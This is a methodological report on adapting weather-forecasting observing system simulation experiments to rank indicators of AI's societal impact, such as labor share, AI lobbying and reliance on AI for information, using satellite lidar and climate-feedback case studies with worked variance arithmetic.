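# Using observing system simulation experiments to choose which indicators of AI's effect on society to collect

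## What these experiments are and why coupling strengths matter

An observing system simulation experiment (OSSE) tests a proposed measurement using synthetic data from a computer model. Researchers treat the model's output as the real world, take imitation measurements from it, and see how well a second model can reconstruct that world with and without the proposed measurement. Meteorologists have used the method for decades to judge satellites and other instruments before anyone builds them. A 2017 law requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, to run OSSEs when it compares observing systems, as Zeng, Atlas and colleagues (2020) report in *Use of Observing System Simulation Experiments in the United States*.

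The reason for running these experiments is mostly financial. *Collaboration on Observing System Simulation Experiments (Joint OSSE)* (Andersson and Masutani, 2010) describes the practical aim as finding out which instruments deserve investment and give the best value. Under one proposal, NASA and NOAA would each have spent $150 million on a particular type of data. According to Zeng and colleagues, a joint OSSE showed that the data could not meet the minimum requirements for improving weather forecasts, and that buying them was not in the national interest.

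A statistics office or research institute that wants to follow AI's effect on society has much the same problem and less money. It has many candidate indicators to choose from. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out indicators for decision makers, arranged by what they can observe and act on. If the office can fund only some of these, an OSSE can rank them by how much each would reduce uncertainty about a quantity the office cares about, given the data it already has. In this report, that quantity is how strongly economic, political and cultural change reinforce one another.

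### The five steps

The procedure that Masutani, Schlatter and colleagues, in *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, lay out for weather forecasting carries over to other fields with little change:

1. **Truth run.** Researchers let a realistic model run freely and keep the output as a stand-in for reality. Meteorologists call it the nature run. It need not reproduce any actual year, but its statistics should match those of the real system.
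2. **Synthetic observations.** They read values from the truth run where and when an instrument would report, and add realistic errors, gaps and delays. They do this for the existing measurements as well as the candidate.
3. **Estimation without the candidate.** A second model takes in the synthetic versions of the existing measurements only.
4. **Estimation with the candidate.** The same model takes in the same data plus the candidate's.
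5. **Comparison.** The researchers compare both estimates with the truth run. The drop in error from step 3 to step 4 is what the candidate contributes.

The comparison in step 5 is impossible in real life because nobody has a complete record of the true state of the atmosphere, let alone of a society.

Step 2 requires an observation operator, the rule that converts the model's variables into the values an instrument would measure or a statistical office would publish. A weather model holds temperature and humidity while a satellite measures radiation, so the operator has to calculate the radiation from the model's variables. Privé, in *Observing System Simulation Experiments and their Requirements*, notes that the operator used to create the synthetic data may need to differ from the one in the estimating system. A model of society might include a variable that no office publishes, such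 as "human influence over the economy", and the operator would have to convert it into a series that is published.

Representativeness error is the gap between what an indicator measures and the model variable it stands for. It can be large even when the measurement is exact. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem for figures on AI adoption. It points out that everyone could use AI to write all their code without losing power in any important sense. Even an exact count of AI users therefore wouldn't show whether people had lost power.

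### One update, with numbers

Steps 3 and 4 both use data assimilation, which means combining a model's forecast with observations, each weighted by its uncertainty, to estimate states and parameters (more on those two terms below). The simplest case involves a single number. Suppose a model forecasts that some quantity is 10, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical miss is about 2. A measurement then comes in at 13, with an error variance of 1. If the two errors are independent and bell-shaped, the inverses of the variances add up:

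1 / posterior variance = 1/4 + 1/1 = 1.25, so the posterior variance is 0.8.

The estimate moves 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 of the way from the forecast to the measurement, from 10 to 12.4. The prior uncertainty is the spread of plausible values before the data arrive (variance 4), and the posterior uncertainty is the spread afterwards (variance 0.8).

The variance calculation doesn't use the measured value, 13, so in this simple case an analyst can work out how much a measurement will help before anyone takes it. Simulation is useful when the model is nonlinear, when errors build up over time, or when the estimating model is wrong in ways that a formula doesn't capture.

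Step 3 has to include the existing data because a new measurement reduces the variance less when similar data are already available. In this example, the first measurement reduces the variance by 3.2, to 0.8. A second measurement of the same quality reduces it by only 0.36, to about 0.44. An office that tested each candidate as if it had no other data would therefore overrate anything that duplicates what it already collects. Representativeness error also counts toward a measurement's error variance. If it adds 3 to the error variance of the first measurement, the total becomes 4, and the posterior variance with that measurement alone is 2 instead of 0.8.

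### Real data, and models that resemble each other too much

For a measurement that already exists, researchers can run an observing system experiment (OSE) instead. They make forecasts with all the real data, repeat them without one source, and record the loss of skill. An OSE needs no truth run, but it cannot assess an instrument that has produced no data.

Withholding an existing instrument's data can serve as a check on an OSSE. In *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, Hoffman and Atlas (2016) ask researchers to confirm that existing instruments have about the same impact in the simulated world as in the real one. If withholding a satellite's data reduces accuracy far more in the simulation than in reality, there is little reason to trust the simulation's results for a satellite that doesn't exist yet. They also ask for realistic differences between the model that generates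 the truth run and the model that produces the estimates.

In an identical twin experiment there are no such differences, because one model produces both simulations. *An Assessment of Ensemble Kalman Filter and Azouani-Olson-Titi Algorithms for Data Assimilation* (2024) uses this design to compare estimation methods, with two simulations that start from different conditions but follow the same equations. The design is useful for debugging a method but risky for choosing an instrument. Masutani and colleagues explain that forecasts in such experiments look too good, since every error comes from the starting point and none from wrong equations. A few observations may be enough to correct the estimate. The design can also make instruments look less useful than they are. Extra data stop helping sooner than they would in reality, which undervalues instruments with wide coverage, and the experiment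 can't show the benefit of an instrument that mainly corrects the model's own errors.

A fraternal twin experiment uses two different models. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two weather models usually resemble each other more than either resembles the atmosphere. I expect the same of any two models of society built by economists with similar training.

A twin experiment also isn't necessarily a full OSSE. *Bayesian Learning and Predictability in a Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Model* (2012), a study of aquatic ecosystems, presents its twin experiments mainly as a check on the inference method. It says an OSSE would require repeated runs and careful attention to the parts and costs of the observing system.

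### From states to coupling strengths

The state of a model is the set of quantities that change as it runs, such as air pressure today or labor's share of income this year. A parameter is a number in the equations that governs how the state changes. A coupling strength is a parameter that sets how much a change in one part of society moves another part per unit of time. Weather OSSEs mostly score forecasts of the state, but the question about AI and society is largely about parameters.

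Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden AI takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. As AI replaces people, all three depend on them less, and the loss of human influence in one adds to the loss in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them earn more. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports citizens whose labor no longer pays, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment and possibly extinction.

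These systems can check each other, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between them don't inherently favor human values and can spread harm as easily as correct it. They support this with mechanisms and historical examples such as tobacco lobbying, and leave open where any tipping points lie. Later work hasn't settled the question. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, attributes the amplification to "structural coupling" between the three systems, but describes that coupling only in words. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places the start of the spiral in culture, with misaligned culture affecting politics, then economic regulation, then speeding up AI adoption, which in turn affects culture.

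Whether the links exist is only part of what matters here. A toy model shows why their strength decides the outcome. Let *e*, *p* and *c* be the loss of human influence in the economy, politics and culture. Suppose each loss heals at a rate of 0.2 per year if left alone, and each system pushes each of the others at a rate *k*:

d*e*/d*t* = −0.2*e* + *k*(*p* + *c*), with equations of the same form for *p* and *c*.

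Adding the three equations shows that the total loss changes at a rate of 2*k* − 0.2 per year. With *k* = 0.08, the total shrinks by about 4% a year, and a disturbance of size 1 falls to 0.30 after thirty years. With *k* = 0.12, it grows by about 4% a year and reaches 3.3 over the same period. The threshold between shrinking and growing is *k* = 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a real society would have limits that stop a loss from growing forever, but a modest difference in coupling can still determine whether a shock fades or grows. Checks and balances would enter the model as negative links, and a fair test has to allow for them.

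*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on how well societal systems serve people now, which its proponents may have misjudged. In a model, this is uncertainty about the initial state, and a precise estimate of *k* would not remove it.

### What data can reveal about a link

Researchers can't measure *k* directly, but they can run the model many times with different values of *k* and see how strongly *k* correlates with the quantity they plan to measure. If the relationships are linear and the distributions are bell-shaped, the measurement reduces the variance of *k* by a fraction equal to that correlation squared, times the fraction by which it reduces the quantity's own variance. The measurement in the earlier example reduced the quantity's variance by 80%, so with a correlation of 0.5, it removes 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, of the variance of *k*. An indicator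 can therefore track its own subject very well and still reduce uncertainty about a coupling strength only modestly.

In the toy model, two years after a disturbance of size 1 starts in the economy, the economic loss is 0.69 with weak links and 0.71 with strong ones. That difference is too small to detect given ordinary measurement error. The political loss is 0.12 with weak links and 0.19 with strong ones, so political data are more useful for estimating *k*, even though most of the disturbance is in the economy.

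A parameter is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, distinguish one of its values from another. If it isn't, measuring the same quantities more precisely won't help. For example, if the toy model includes only the economy and politics, with a separate strength for each direction, and politics starts undisturbed, then a record of the economy alone depends only on the product of the two strengths. Strengths of 0.1 and 0.4 therefore produce exactly the same record as 0.2 and 0.2. Adding a political series would distinguish the two cases.

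Records can also be too short. In a twin experiment in *Data assimilation for massive autonomous systems based on second-order adjoint method* (2016), the uncertainty of the estimated parameter could not be determined when the record covered only 0.2 of the study's unit of time. A few years of AI data may likewise be too little to learn about slow social feedbacks. It is better to find this out in a simulation than after paying for a decade of surveys, although success in a simulation is less conclusive than failure. *Nonlinear Statistical Data Assimilation for HVCRA Neurons in the Avian Song System* (2016), which studies songbird brain cells, treats a successful twin experiment as a strong indication, but not proof, that a data set is complete enough.

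### Three candidates, and no published test of them

The three candidate indicators come from different parts of the loop:

- **Labor share:** the part of national income that goes to workers.
- **AI-industry lobbying spend:** what AI companies pay to influence legislation and regulation.
- **Reliance on AI for information:** how far people depend on AI systems for news, answers and advice.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the labor share and studying AI's role in lobbying, which is a way to turn economic power into political power. Reliance on AI for information serves as a proxy for AI's influence on culture.

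Searches of preprint servers and the wider web, repeated in October 2026, found no published OSSE on any of the three. Some related work comes close. Sawada and Hanazaki (2020) ran an OSSE on a model of people living with floods. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates feedback loops among those who build, fund and regulate AI evaluations, partly because nobody can observe a system's true capability directly, but its purpose is to test hypotheses about incentives. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* links public awareness, policy and elite capture in a set of equations. Zeng and colleagues want future OSSEs to include social systems, but by this they mean the effect of weather information on lives and property.

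Any ranking of the three indicators is therefore a worked illustration that depends on the models researchers choose to build. The Global Modeling and Assimilation Office, a NASA group that runs OSSEs, advises against running one when researchers can't model the phenomenon, can't simulate the new observations or can't assimilate them. A yearly lobbying total is easy to simulate, but it is much less certain that anyone can model the society that produces it.

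## Testing a wind-measuring satellite before launch

Forecasters get complete wind profiles, from the ground to the upper atmosphere, only from weather balloons and a few ground radars. Oceans and thinly populated regions have few of either. A Doppler wind lidar on a satellite could fill the gap. The lidar fires laser pulses into the air and measures the light that scatters back. Moving air shifts the light's frequency, which reveals the wind speed along the beam. According to Masutani and colleagues, researchers have tested this instrument in OSSEs more than any other.

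The European satellite Aeolus carried a wind lidar into orbit in 2018. NASA cancelled a mission to test one from the Space Shuttle. But NASA's project page, *SPAce Readiness Coherent Lidar Experiment*, quotes a 1996 judgement by the office planning the next US weather satellites that direct wind measurements would help forecasts more than any other new observation from space.

The simulations began long before either project. *Observing System Simulation Experiments to Assess the Potential Impact*, by Atlas, Bucci and colleagues, traces them to the research that followed the first weather satellites in the 1960s, and Masutani and colleagues cite a 1975 study among the early examples. Some early results were badly wrong, and by 1985 researchers had noticed that their OSSEs exaggerated the benefit of satellite temperature soundings. Masutani and colleagues list the likely causes: the synthetic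 soundings had oversimplified errors, clouds blocked too few soundings, the estimating system was given the exact size of the errors, and nobody had simulated the mistakes made in converting radiation into temperature. Much of the modern procedure exists to prevent these faults.

### A truth run with the right clouds

The truth run for a wind lidar needs realistic clouds, because they determine how many wind measurements the simulated satellite makes and at what heights. Thick cloud blocks the laser, but cloud also reflects light and so provides a target.

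Masutani and colleagues checked this for their truth run, which came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and covered one month from 5 February 1993. Its total cloud cover differed from three sets of observations no more than those sets differed from each other. High cloud looked too extensive, but the observations weren't reliable enough to prove it. Low cloud was clearly too sparse over the oceans and too extensive over snow, so the researchers corrected both.

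The same run was unusable for the tropics, where its weather drifted away from a realistic state for several weeks. Researchers usually discard the first two or three weeks of any truth run anyway, because the run starts from real weather and takes that long to become independent of it.

Later truth runs are much bigger. NASA's covers two years on a 7 km grid and divides the atmosphere into almost 900 million boxes. Hoffman and Atlas report that it took just over 75 days of dedicated computing and fills nearly 4 petabytes. Its cloudiness still differs from reality in ways that could affect some experiments, and they conclude that a truth run can be valid for one OSSE and invalid for another. In *Some General and Fundamental Requirements for Designing Observing System Simulation Experiments (OSSEs)*, Errico and Privé say that matching the usual climate statistics is neither necessary nor sufficient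 for validity, and that the requirements depend on the question being studied.

Some researchers have instead used a reconstruction of real past weather as the truth. Masutani and colleagues object that each new batch of data shifts such a reconstruction onto a slightly different path, so it jumps in ways that the atmosphere doesn't. It also inherits the gaps and biases of the instruments that supplied the data, which can make a new instrument look better or worse than it is. A history of an economy pieced together from official statistics would have the same problems.

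### Faking the measurements

The easy way to simulate existing instruments is to take the times and places of real measurements from the archives and read the truth run at those points. This gives a realistic number of observations but ignores how people respond to the weather. Pilots plan routes according to wind and turbulence, and captains avoid storms. Storms in the truth run are in different places, so a simulated ship may report from inside a hurricane that a real captain would have avoided. Hoffman and Atlas suggest finding a real day with winds similar to those in the truth run and copying that day's flight paths.

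Because a lidar that hasn't flown has no archive of observations to copy, American researchers built a program called the Doppler Lidar Simulation Model, and Europeans built a similar one, LIPAS, to prepare for Aeolus. The American program adds cloud effects at the scale of a laser beam, about 100 meters, which is far finer than the truth run's grid. LIPAS simulates variations in airborne particles (aerosols), the way cloud layers overlap, and the performance of the instrument. Aerosols were a weak point because the weather models of the time represented clouds reasonably well but not aerosols.

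The general recipe for a synthetic observation is:

synthetic observation = *H*(truth run) + representativeness error + instrument error

The observation operator, *H*, converts the truth run to radiation for a satellite. It may also interpolate the run to the right location and average over the area in the instrument's view. The representativeness error has to cover flaws in *H* and small-scale variation that the truth run lacks.

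If the estimating system interprets the simulated data with the same *H* that was used to create them, any flaw in the conversion cancels out. Masutani's group avoided this by using one radiation program to create the satellite data and another to assimilate them. Hoffman and Atlas caution that the errors may still be unrealistic with two programs, though using only one is certain to leave some errors out.

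### How large to make the errors

Researchers can't observe the error of a real measurement directly because they don't know the true value, but they can calculate the difference between each measurement and the forecast for the same place and time. If measurement errors and forecast errors are independent, the variance of these differences is the sum of the two error variances.

Researchers can use that to tune the simulation. Suppose the differences have a variance of 2.5 in reality but 1.6 in the simulation with error-free synthetic observations. Adding random errors with a variance of 0.9 to the synthetic observations makes the two variances match. The added errors also change the next forecast, so researchers may need to repeat the adjustment. Hoffman and Atlas report that one round was enough for balloon data in the OSSE system built on NASA's 7 km truth run.

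The total can match even when two errors offset each other. If the two models are too similar, the simulated forecasts will be too good. Their error variance might be 1.0 instead of 1.6, and the tuning would then add an error variance of 1.5 to the observations. The simulation would pass the test with an unrealistically good model and unrealistically bad instruments. A similar problem arises when researchers tune average errors as well as random ones. Hoffman and Atlas warn that the researchers may then attribute the forecast model's bias to an unbiased instrument.

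None of this works for an instrument that has never produced data. Zeng and colleagues recommend running the OSSE at least twice, with a best case and a worst case for the instrument's errors. The best case is usually what the designers expect, but the worst case is harder to define because it includes problems nobody has thought of.

Some OSSEs leave out the errors altogether. The system that NOAA was replacing in 2016 added no errors to its simulated balloon and other conventional observations, or to its simulated radio occultation soundings, a type of satellite measurement. The replacement adds random errors and biases to both.

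### Checking the whole system

The estimating model has to differ from the truth run's model by about as much as a good forecast model differs from the atmosphere. Researchers can test this by starting the estimating model from the truth run's exact state and comparing how fast its forecast goes wrong with how fast its forecasts of real weather go wrong. Hoffman and Atlas report that the US forecast model predicted NASA's truth run somewhat better than the real atmosphere, but the gap was small enough for them to rule out a twin problem, in which the two models are too alike.

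Researchers then launch a pair of forecasts, one with the candidate and one without, every few days so that the cases are reasonably independent. Common scores include the root-mean-square error and the anomaly correlation. The anomaly correlation compares the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting ordinary seasonal weather, such as a cold January.

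Testing an instrument on a handful of cases isn't enough, because some weather is easier to predict than other weather, and one storm can by chance make an instrument look better or worse than it is. Atlas and colleagues ran a quick OSSE on a single storm, Hurricane Ivan of 2004, and found that simulated lidar winds greatly improved its predicted direction. They regard such experiments only as a supplement to full ones, and Zeng and colleagues strongly caution against using them to design observing systems.

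The last check compares the simulation with real withholding experiments, or OSEs. One sensitive version uses the start of the truth run, when simulated and real weather are still almost the same. Researchers assimilate real balloon data in one experiment and synthetic balloon data in another, and the results should stay close together for the first days. They then add one more instrument to both experiments. If the results separate, the researchers have probably simulated that instrument badly.

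Where the simulation consistently exaggerates, researchers can scale its results down. Suppose that withholding balloon data reduces forecast skill by four hours in reality and six in the simulation. (Losing four hours means that a 96-hour forecast is only as good as a 100-hour forecast was with the balloon data.) The simulation overstates the effect by half, so researchers would reduce a simulated lidar gain of six hours to four. This correction assumes that the simulation overstates the effect of lidar winds by the same factor, which is a strong assumption when the lidar measures over oceans and the balloons mostly rise over land.

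### What the lidar simulations predicted

In experiments from 1985 onward, wind data corrected errors more effectively than temperature and pressure data. The average gain in the Northern Hemisphere was modest, but in about 10% of cases the forecasts of weather systems over the United States improved significantly, a benefit that is easy to miss in an average score. In later experiments, most of the gain came from winds above roughly 5.5 km.

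Atlas and colleagues give numbers for a more elaborate test. The truth run covered three and a half months and included several tropical cyclones. A different NASA model, with a grid twice as coarse, assimilated the synthetic data. The researchers compared simulated and real data impacts to validate the system, then made 14 five-day forecasts. Adding an idealized space lidar had these effects:

| Measure | Simulated effect of lidar winds |
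|---|---|
| Useful forecast range, Southern Hemisphere | 12 to 18 hours longer |
| Useful forecast range, Northern Hemisphere | 3 to 6 hours longer |
| Position error, all cyclones | 10% smaller |
| Position error, very intense cyclones | more than 200 km smaller |
| Landfall error, two storms hitting the United States | about 150 miles smaller for each |

The improvements were larger in the Southern Hemisphere, as one would expect, because it is mostly ocean and has fewer balloons, so the lidar data overlapped less with existing measurements. The improvements also depended on coverage, and disappeared when the researchers assimilated only a single line of lidar data.

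These figures are best treated as an upper limit. Fourteen forecasts is a small sample, the landfall result comes from only two storms, and a real lidar would perform worse than an idealized one. Masutani and colleagues say that the benefit of a wind lidar is usually smaller than its developers expect once other sources of wind information, including the forecast itself, are taken into account.

OSSEs may be more dependable for comparing designs than for predicting absolute gains, since flaws in the truth run affect both designs. Atlas and colleagues compared two lidars proposed for the International Space Station. Both reduced wind errors in the tropics, but the optical autocovariance wind lidar reduced them substantially more. Such comparisons can still go wrong if a flaw affects one design more than the other. For example, a model that simulates particles poorly would make it hard to rank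 two lidars that respond differently to particles.

### Aeolus and other satellites that flew

In the 2000s, European researchers ran OSSEs for Aeolus using LIPAS, a program that simulates the satellite's wind measurements. They also tested whether their two models were so similar that the experiments overstated the satellite's benefit. Aeolus was then due to launch in 2011, but it launched in 2018. In trials at the European Centre, its real measurements improved forecasts, and the centre began using them in its daily forecasting in January 2020.

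The simulations correctly predicted that lidar winds would help. The size of the benefit is harder to compare, because the American figures in the table are for an idealized instrument, while Aeolus measured the wind along only one line of sight. The forecast models and the rest of the observing network had also improved by 2018, which left less error for the lidar to remove. Errico and Privé consider this a general problem, since the assimilation system and the other instruments will probably change before a tested instrument is in use.

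Predictions for other instruments matched outcomes more closely. OSSEs predicted the relative benefit of two satellite radars that measure sea-surface winds, one European and one American, before they were launched, and real data later confirmed the prediction. OSSEs also estimated the benefit of AIRS, an infrared instrument that measures temperature and humidity. They showed how much this benefit depended on removing the effect of clouds from the data, which real data also confirmed.

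Zeng and colleagues say that OSSEs correctly determined the quantitative potential of several satellites before launch. Robert Atlas, who led many of the experiments, is a coauthor of that paper and of the other accounts of these successes. None of these accounts gives a full count of predictions, including failed ones, so they show that the method can work but not how often. Researchers also have incentives to get the answer that a sponsor wants. Errico and Privé list conflicts of interest among the challenges for OSSEs and remark that customers may prefer poor OSSEs.

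### A purchase the simulation argued against

NASA and NOAA ran their joint OSSE on the $150 million data purchases, described earlier, to find out how good the data would have to be to improve forecasts. Setting such a requirement is more useful than asking whether the data have any value, because almost any data have some. It also makes it harder to justify a purchase afterwards by pointing to whichever score happened to improve. But Zeng and colleagues don't give the type of data, the year or the threshold, so outsiders can't check whether the decision was right. The agencies never bought the data, so there is also no real-world result to compare with the simulation.

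A full OSSE costs a tiny fraction of what a satellite costs, but it takes considerable staff and computing time. The US Naval Research Laboratory has often used substitutes. In a "historical" OSSE, researchers keep the real data from existing instruments and simulate only the new one. This saves a great deal of work and lets them study actual storms, but Zeng and colleagues advise caution in using such results to design an observing system. *Role of OSSEs* (Atlas and Hoffman, 2019) lists four critical questions about any study, and the first is whether it will be finished soon enough to be useful.

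### Radio occultation and diminishing returns

In radio occultation, a satellite receives signals that GPS and similar navigation satellites have sent through the atmosphere, which bends and delays the signals. The delay reveals the temperature and humidity along the signal's path. NOAA has used these measurements in its global forecasts since May 2007.

Hoffman and Atlas explain that radio occultation soundings both provide information about the atmosphere and help forecasters correct other instruments. Suppose a satellite radiometer reads one degree warmer than the forecast on average. The radiometer may be too warm, the model may be too cold, or both may be partly wrong, and more radiometer data can't show which. This is the identifiability problem from the previous section. Radio occultation has almost no average error, so if its soundings agree with the model, the radiometer is at fault.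 Forecasters can then correct the radiometer's readings, so even a small amount of unbiased data can make a large amount of biased data more useful.

Each additional batch of soundings improves forecasts less. NOAA reported to Congress that one set of commercial radio occultation data it bought was similar in quality to data from some government partners' sensors, and that its overall effect on forecasts was neutral to slightly positive. This is consistent with diminishing returns, but the effect could also be small because the forecasting system didn't make good use of the data.

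Masutani and colleagues explain that gains from new data are usually small in a well-observed system because, in many places, the estimate of the atmosphere is already more accurate than most of the individual measurements behind it. Leaving the existing data out of the test therefore makes a candidate instrument look better than it is, and the error is especially large in weather forecasting. A simulated atmosphere without observations drifts, and after about 15 days it resembles the true one no more than a random day from the same month of another year would. Even poor data prevent this, so they look valuable in such a test. Errico and Privé list a baseline with few or no observations among the common shortcuts.

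How quickly returns diminish depends on whether the measurements share an error. The table below continues the example from the previous section, with a prior variance of 4 and an independent error variance of 1 for each measurement. In the last column, the measurements also share an error with a variance of 0.5, as they might if their instruments all had the same fault.

| Number of measurements | Posterior variance, independent errors only | Posterior variance, with a shared error |
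|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Going from 4 measurements to 16 removes 74% of the remaining variance if the measurements have independent errors and 22% if they share an error. With a shared error, the variance cannot fall below 0.44, however many measurements the office buys. Radio occultation should be closer to the independent case because its average error is so small. Its returns may also diminish more slowly than the table implies, since new soundings fall in new places. Ten surveys with the same badly worded question would be closer to the shared-error case.

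### Which observations deserve the credit

Withholding experiments test one source at a time, and each requires a new set of forecasts. Forecast sensitivity to observations (FSO) is a faster alternative because one calculation covers every instrument. It starts with the improvement from all the data combined and works backward through a simplified, linear version of the forecast model to calculate how much each observation contributed.

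FSO and withholding can give very different answers for the same instrument. Two identical measurements from the example above, with independent errors, together reduce the variance from 4 to 0.44, a drop of 3.56. If that drop is divided equally, each measurement accounts for 1.78. Withholding either one raises the variance from 0.44 to only 0.80, a difference of 0.36. Both figures are correct, but an office deciding whether to cancel one of two similar surveys should use 0.36, and an office considering cancelling both should use the full 3.56.

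The linear approximation limits FSO to short forecasts, usually one or two days. The approximation fails much sooner in models that simulate individual storm clouds. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison in which it failed after 54 hours in a global model with an 80 km grid, and after 1.5 hours in a regional model with a 2.2 km grid. A variant of FSO avoids the linear model by estimating the sensitivities from many slightly different forecasts.

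FSO can also identify observations that make a forecast worse. There are always some, partly because measurements contain random errors and partly because assimilation systems are imperfect. Researchers at the University of Maryland used the ensemble method to find and delete the most harmful observations, for example the worst 10%. Zeng and colleagues report that this greatly improved the forecasts. They recommend combining the method with OSSEs, since an OSSE measures the effect of the proposed instrument but not what each of the other instruments contributes.

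Hu and colleagues distinguish between how much an observation changes an estimate and how much it improves the estimate. Many measures of an observation's influence record the amount of change, which can be large even when the measurement is bad. In an OSSE, researchers can tell whether the change was an improvement by comparing the estimate with the truth run.

### Same data, opposite verdicts

Clouds and rain change the radiation that satellites measure, and forecasters long discarded the affected readings because their systems couldn't interpret them. Zeng and colleagues report that in 2018 these readings had no measurable effect on forecasts in the operational US system but were the most valuable source of observations in the European Centre's more advanced system.

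Because these were real data, a bad truth run or unrealistic errors could not have caused the disagreement. Even with a perfect truth run, an OSSE built around the US system could have led its users to conclude that an instrument for measuring radiation through cloud was a waste of money. Errico and Privé write that the results depend on how a system uses observations, not simply on how good the observations might be. According to Hoffman and Atlas, the US system also assimilated only 145 (about 6%) of the 2,378 channels in which AIRS measures radiation.

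Rankings also depend on what the forecast is for. Hu and colleagues note that satellite sounders and weather balloons help global forecasts most, while radar and aircraft data are currently the most useful for detailed regional ones. In the lidar experiments of Atlas and colleagues, the wind data improved predictions of a hurricane's track more when fed into a global model, and predictions of its maximum wind more when fed into a regional one.

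Zeng and colleagues recommend using the most advanced assimilation method available at any center, because OSSEs sometimes concern instruments that won't operate for decades. Another precaution is to give the same synthetic data to several estimating systems. If they all find a candidate useless, that is fairly good evidence against it. If only one does, the fault may lie with that system. An office that tests social indicators would need the same precaution, since a model with no working link between lobbying and legislation would find lobbying data worthless however accurate they were. (Truth runs that are wrong about society are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

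All of these experiments measure how well a system estimates or predicts the state of the atmosphere. NASA also uses satellites to study the processes that drive the Earth system and the links between its parts, and Zeng and colleagues say that forecast OSSEs are a limited way to judge an instrument's value for that purpose. NASA has therefore added two other kinds of experiment. One tests whether an instrument would measure often enough and in enough places to answer a particular scientific question. The other tests how much scientists could learn from its readings about a particular physical quantity. Climate researchers similarly want measurements that narrow the uncertainty about feedbacks.

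## Choosing climate measurements by what they reveal about feedbacks

A climate feedback is an effect of warming that adds to that warming or reduces it. Melting snow, for example, uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Researchers have to infer the strength of a feedback from slow trends in satellite data, just as the coupling strengths in the toy model of society have to be inferred from other measurements.

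The Climate Absolute Radiance and Refractivity Observatory (CLARREO) is a proposed satellite system that would measure the sunlight and heat leaving the Earth more accurately than existing satellites do. Researchers could also use its measurements to correct those satellites' readings. Supporters justified the cost by estimating how many years sooner CLARREO would narrow the uncertainty about cloud feedback, and how much money an earlier answer would save.

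### From low clouds to climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. According to the National Academies' *Continuity of NASA Earth Observations from Space* (2015), the top of the 90% confidence range for climate sensitivity at the time was about 4 times the bottom. Economic damage rises roughly with the square of the warming, so the top of the range for damage was about 16 times the bottom.

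Sensitivity can be estimated by comparing past warming with its causes, but nobody knows how much air pollution has offset the warming from greenhouse gases. Estimates from records of ancient climates are about as uncertain. CLARREO would help with a third approach, measuring each feedback separately. The National Academies put the uncertainty about cloud feedback at three to four times that of the other feedbacks, mostly because of low clouds. These clouds reflect sunlight but trap little heat. If warming thins them, the Earth absorbs more sunlight and warms further.

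Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, turn this into arithmetic. They measure feedbacks in watts per square meter for each degree of warming, with negative numbers for those that counteract it:

- a warmer planet radiates more heat: −3.2
- the change of temperature with height shifts: −0.6
- the air holds more water vapor, which traps heat: +1.6
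- snow and ice melt: +0.3
- clouds trap more heat: +0.35

These add up to −1.55. Let *c* be the remaining feedback, from changes in the sunlight that clouds reflect. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square meter, so:

climate sensitivity = 3.7 / (1.55 − *c*)

The sensitivity is 2.1 °C if *c* is −0.2, 3.0 °C if *c* is 0.3, and 4.9 °C if *c* is 0.8. Each equal increase in the feedback raises the sensitivity by more than the last, so an error in *c* matters most when *c* is high.

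To get from *c* to something a satellite can observe, Cooke and colleagues divide by the average cooling effect of the sunlight that clouds reflect, about 50 watts per square meter:

cloud trend (% per decade) = 2 × *c* × warming per decade (°C)

With *c* = 0.3 and warming of 0.28 °C per decade, the satellites have to detect a trend of 0.17% per decade. A positive trend means that clouds are reflecting less sunlight.

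Two steps in this chain are weak. Cooke and colleagues hold every other feedback at its average across climate models, and they question whether clouds alone could plausibly account for a sensitivity as high as 10 °C. Air pollution is a harder problem because it also changes clouds, so a decline in pollution could look like a cloud feedback. A more accurate satellite would measure the combined change better but would not separate the two causes. The calculation assumes that better observations of pollution's effect on clouds would be available by 2020.

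### How long a trend takes to detect

A satellite record shows a trend mixed with natural ups and downs, drifts in the instruments, and gaps in what the satellite sees from its orbit. Cooke and colleagues combine these in one formula for the variance of the estimated yearly trend:

σ² = (12 / Δt³) × (σ²var τvar + σ²cal τcal + σ²orbit τorbit)

Δt is the length of the record in years. The three terms in the second bracket stand for natural variability, calibration error and orbit sampling. In each, σ is the size of the error and τ is roughly how many years it persists. Averaging can't remove a calibration error that lasts for the instrument's lifetime, so it does more harm than an error of the same size that changes every month. Because Δt is cubed, doubling the length of the record divides the variance by eight.

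The table gives the terms for CERES with and without CLARREO to correct it. CERES is a set of instruments that have measured the Earth's reflected sunlight and outgoing heat since 2000.

| Source of error | CERES alone | CERES corrected by CLARREO |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variability | 0.6² × 0.8 = 0.29 | 0.6² × 0.8 = 0.29 |
| Calibration | 1² × 10 = 10.00 | 0.15² × 10 = 0.23 |
| Orbit sampling | 0.006² × 1 = 0.00 | 0.21² × 1 = 0.04 |
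| Total | 10.29 | 0.56 |

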